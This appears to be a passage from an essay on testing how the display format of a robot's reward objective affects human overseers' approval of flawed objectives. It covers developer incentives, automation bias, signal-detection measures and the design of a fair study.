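*On Interpretability and Overreliance* found that people can rely too much on interpretable models, and that the amount of overreliance varied between models the researchers considered equally interpretable. Displays that seem equally clear can therefore have different effects, so a designer has to test the particular display rather than just choose "text" or "weights".

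### When the developer chooses the format

A developer who wants approval has a reason to choose display A. In the example with 950 good objectives and 50 bad ones, A's users approve 890 objectives, compared with 680 for B. A team could also arrive at A without intending to mislead anyone, by trying several displays and keeping the one with the best ratings or the highest accuracy on a set of mostly good objectives.

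Explanations may persuade people as well as inform them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when the AI was wrong. Wording can have a similar effect, for example when an improvement seems larger because it is stated as a relative difference.

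Optimizing for ratings could also remove information that an overseer needs. Silva and colleagues point out that two of their formats reduced a table to a sentence stating its main point, yet were rated higher than the table. The sentence averaged 166 against the table's 145 for probabilities, but only 170 against 167 for features.

Explanations don't always persuade, however. Silva and colleagues found that they had no detectable effect on acceptance, and Chen and colleagues found that longer accounts led to more rejections. The effect seems to depend on the display and the reader. This gives the developer an advantage, because they can test several displays before choosing one, while the overseer usually sees only the one they chose.

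Regulation could create the opposite incentive. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that providers may respond with designs that encourage people to correct systems too much. In signal detection terms, such designs would raise c without necessarily raising d′. If d′ didn't rise, overseers would make fewer false acceptances but would also reject more outputs they should have accepted.

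It would be better if someone other than the developer chose the format, or if the developer committed to one before knowing which objectives it would show. The developer could also publish the display's rates of hits and false acceptances from an independent test.

### How to build a fair test

Such a test needs objectives with known faults. Chen and colleagues' design is a good model because each task had a correct version and a version that differed only by one planted error. For a reward display, the faults could include a penalty with the wrong size, an exception hidden in a group, and a real bonus that looks like harmless shaping. Participants also need to know what the robot's owner wants, or they may reject a good objective because their own preferences differ. They should also give a reason for each rejection. Chen and colleagues checked whether the overseer had named the requirement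 that the recommendation broke, which distinguishes finding the fault from general suspicion.

A study comparing formats should put the same information in every display. Otherwise, one display may do better because it includes extra information, such as the alignment score.

Realistic base rates are harder to arrange because they require more judgments. To estimate a false-acceptance rate of 70% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 80 independent judgments of bad objectives. If 5% of the objectives are bad, that takes about 1,600 judgments per display, compared with 160 if half are bad. Researchers could use the balanced set to estimate d′ and c, then calculate the expected accuracy at other base rates. But people who have just seen 20 good objectives may look less carefully at the next one, so at least one group should judge a set with a realistic share of bad objectives.

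Understanding and approval need separate measures. Feature ranking and route prediction can show what people have understood, while hits and false acceptances show how they use that understanding to make decisions. Confidence, liking and workload should also be reported, but not added into the same total. The order of the questions matters too, because asking people to predict a route could make them notice a fault they would otherwise have approved, much as estimating prices first may have helped people notice odd apartments. One group should therefore make its decisions before answering any questions about understanding.

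Finally, the test needs a control group that reads the same description of the robot and its owner's wishes but sees no display of the objective. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included such a group in their first two experiments. For ordinary apartments, people who saw the model in any format estimated prices more accurately than people who didn't see it. For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the model overpriced, people who didn't see the model did better. Comparing only the formats would have missed this harm, because every group that saw the model saw the same wrong price.
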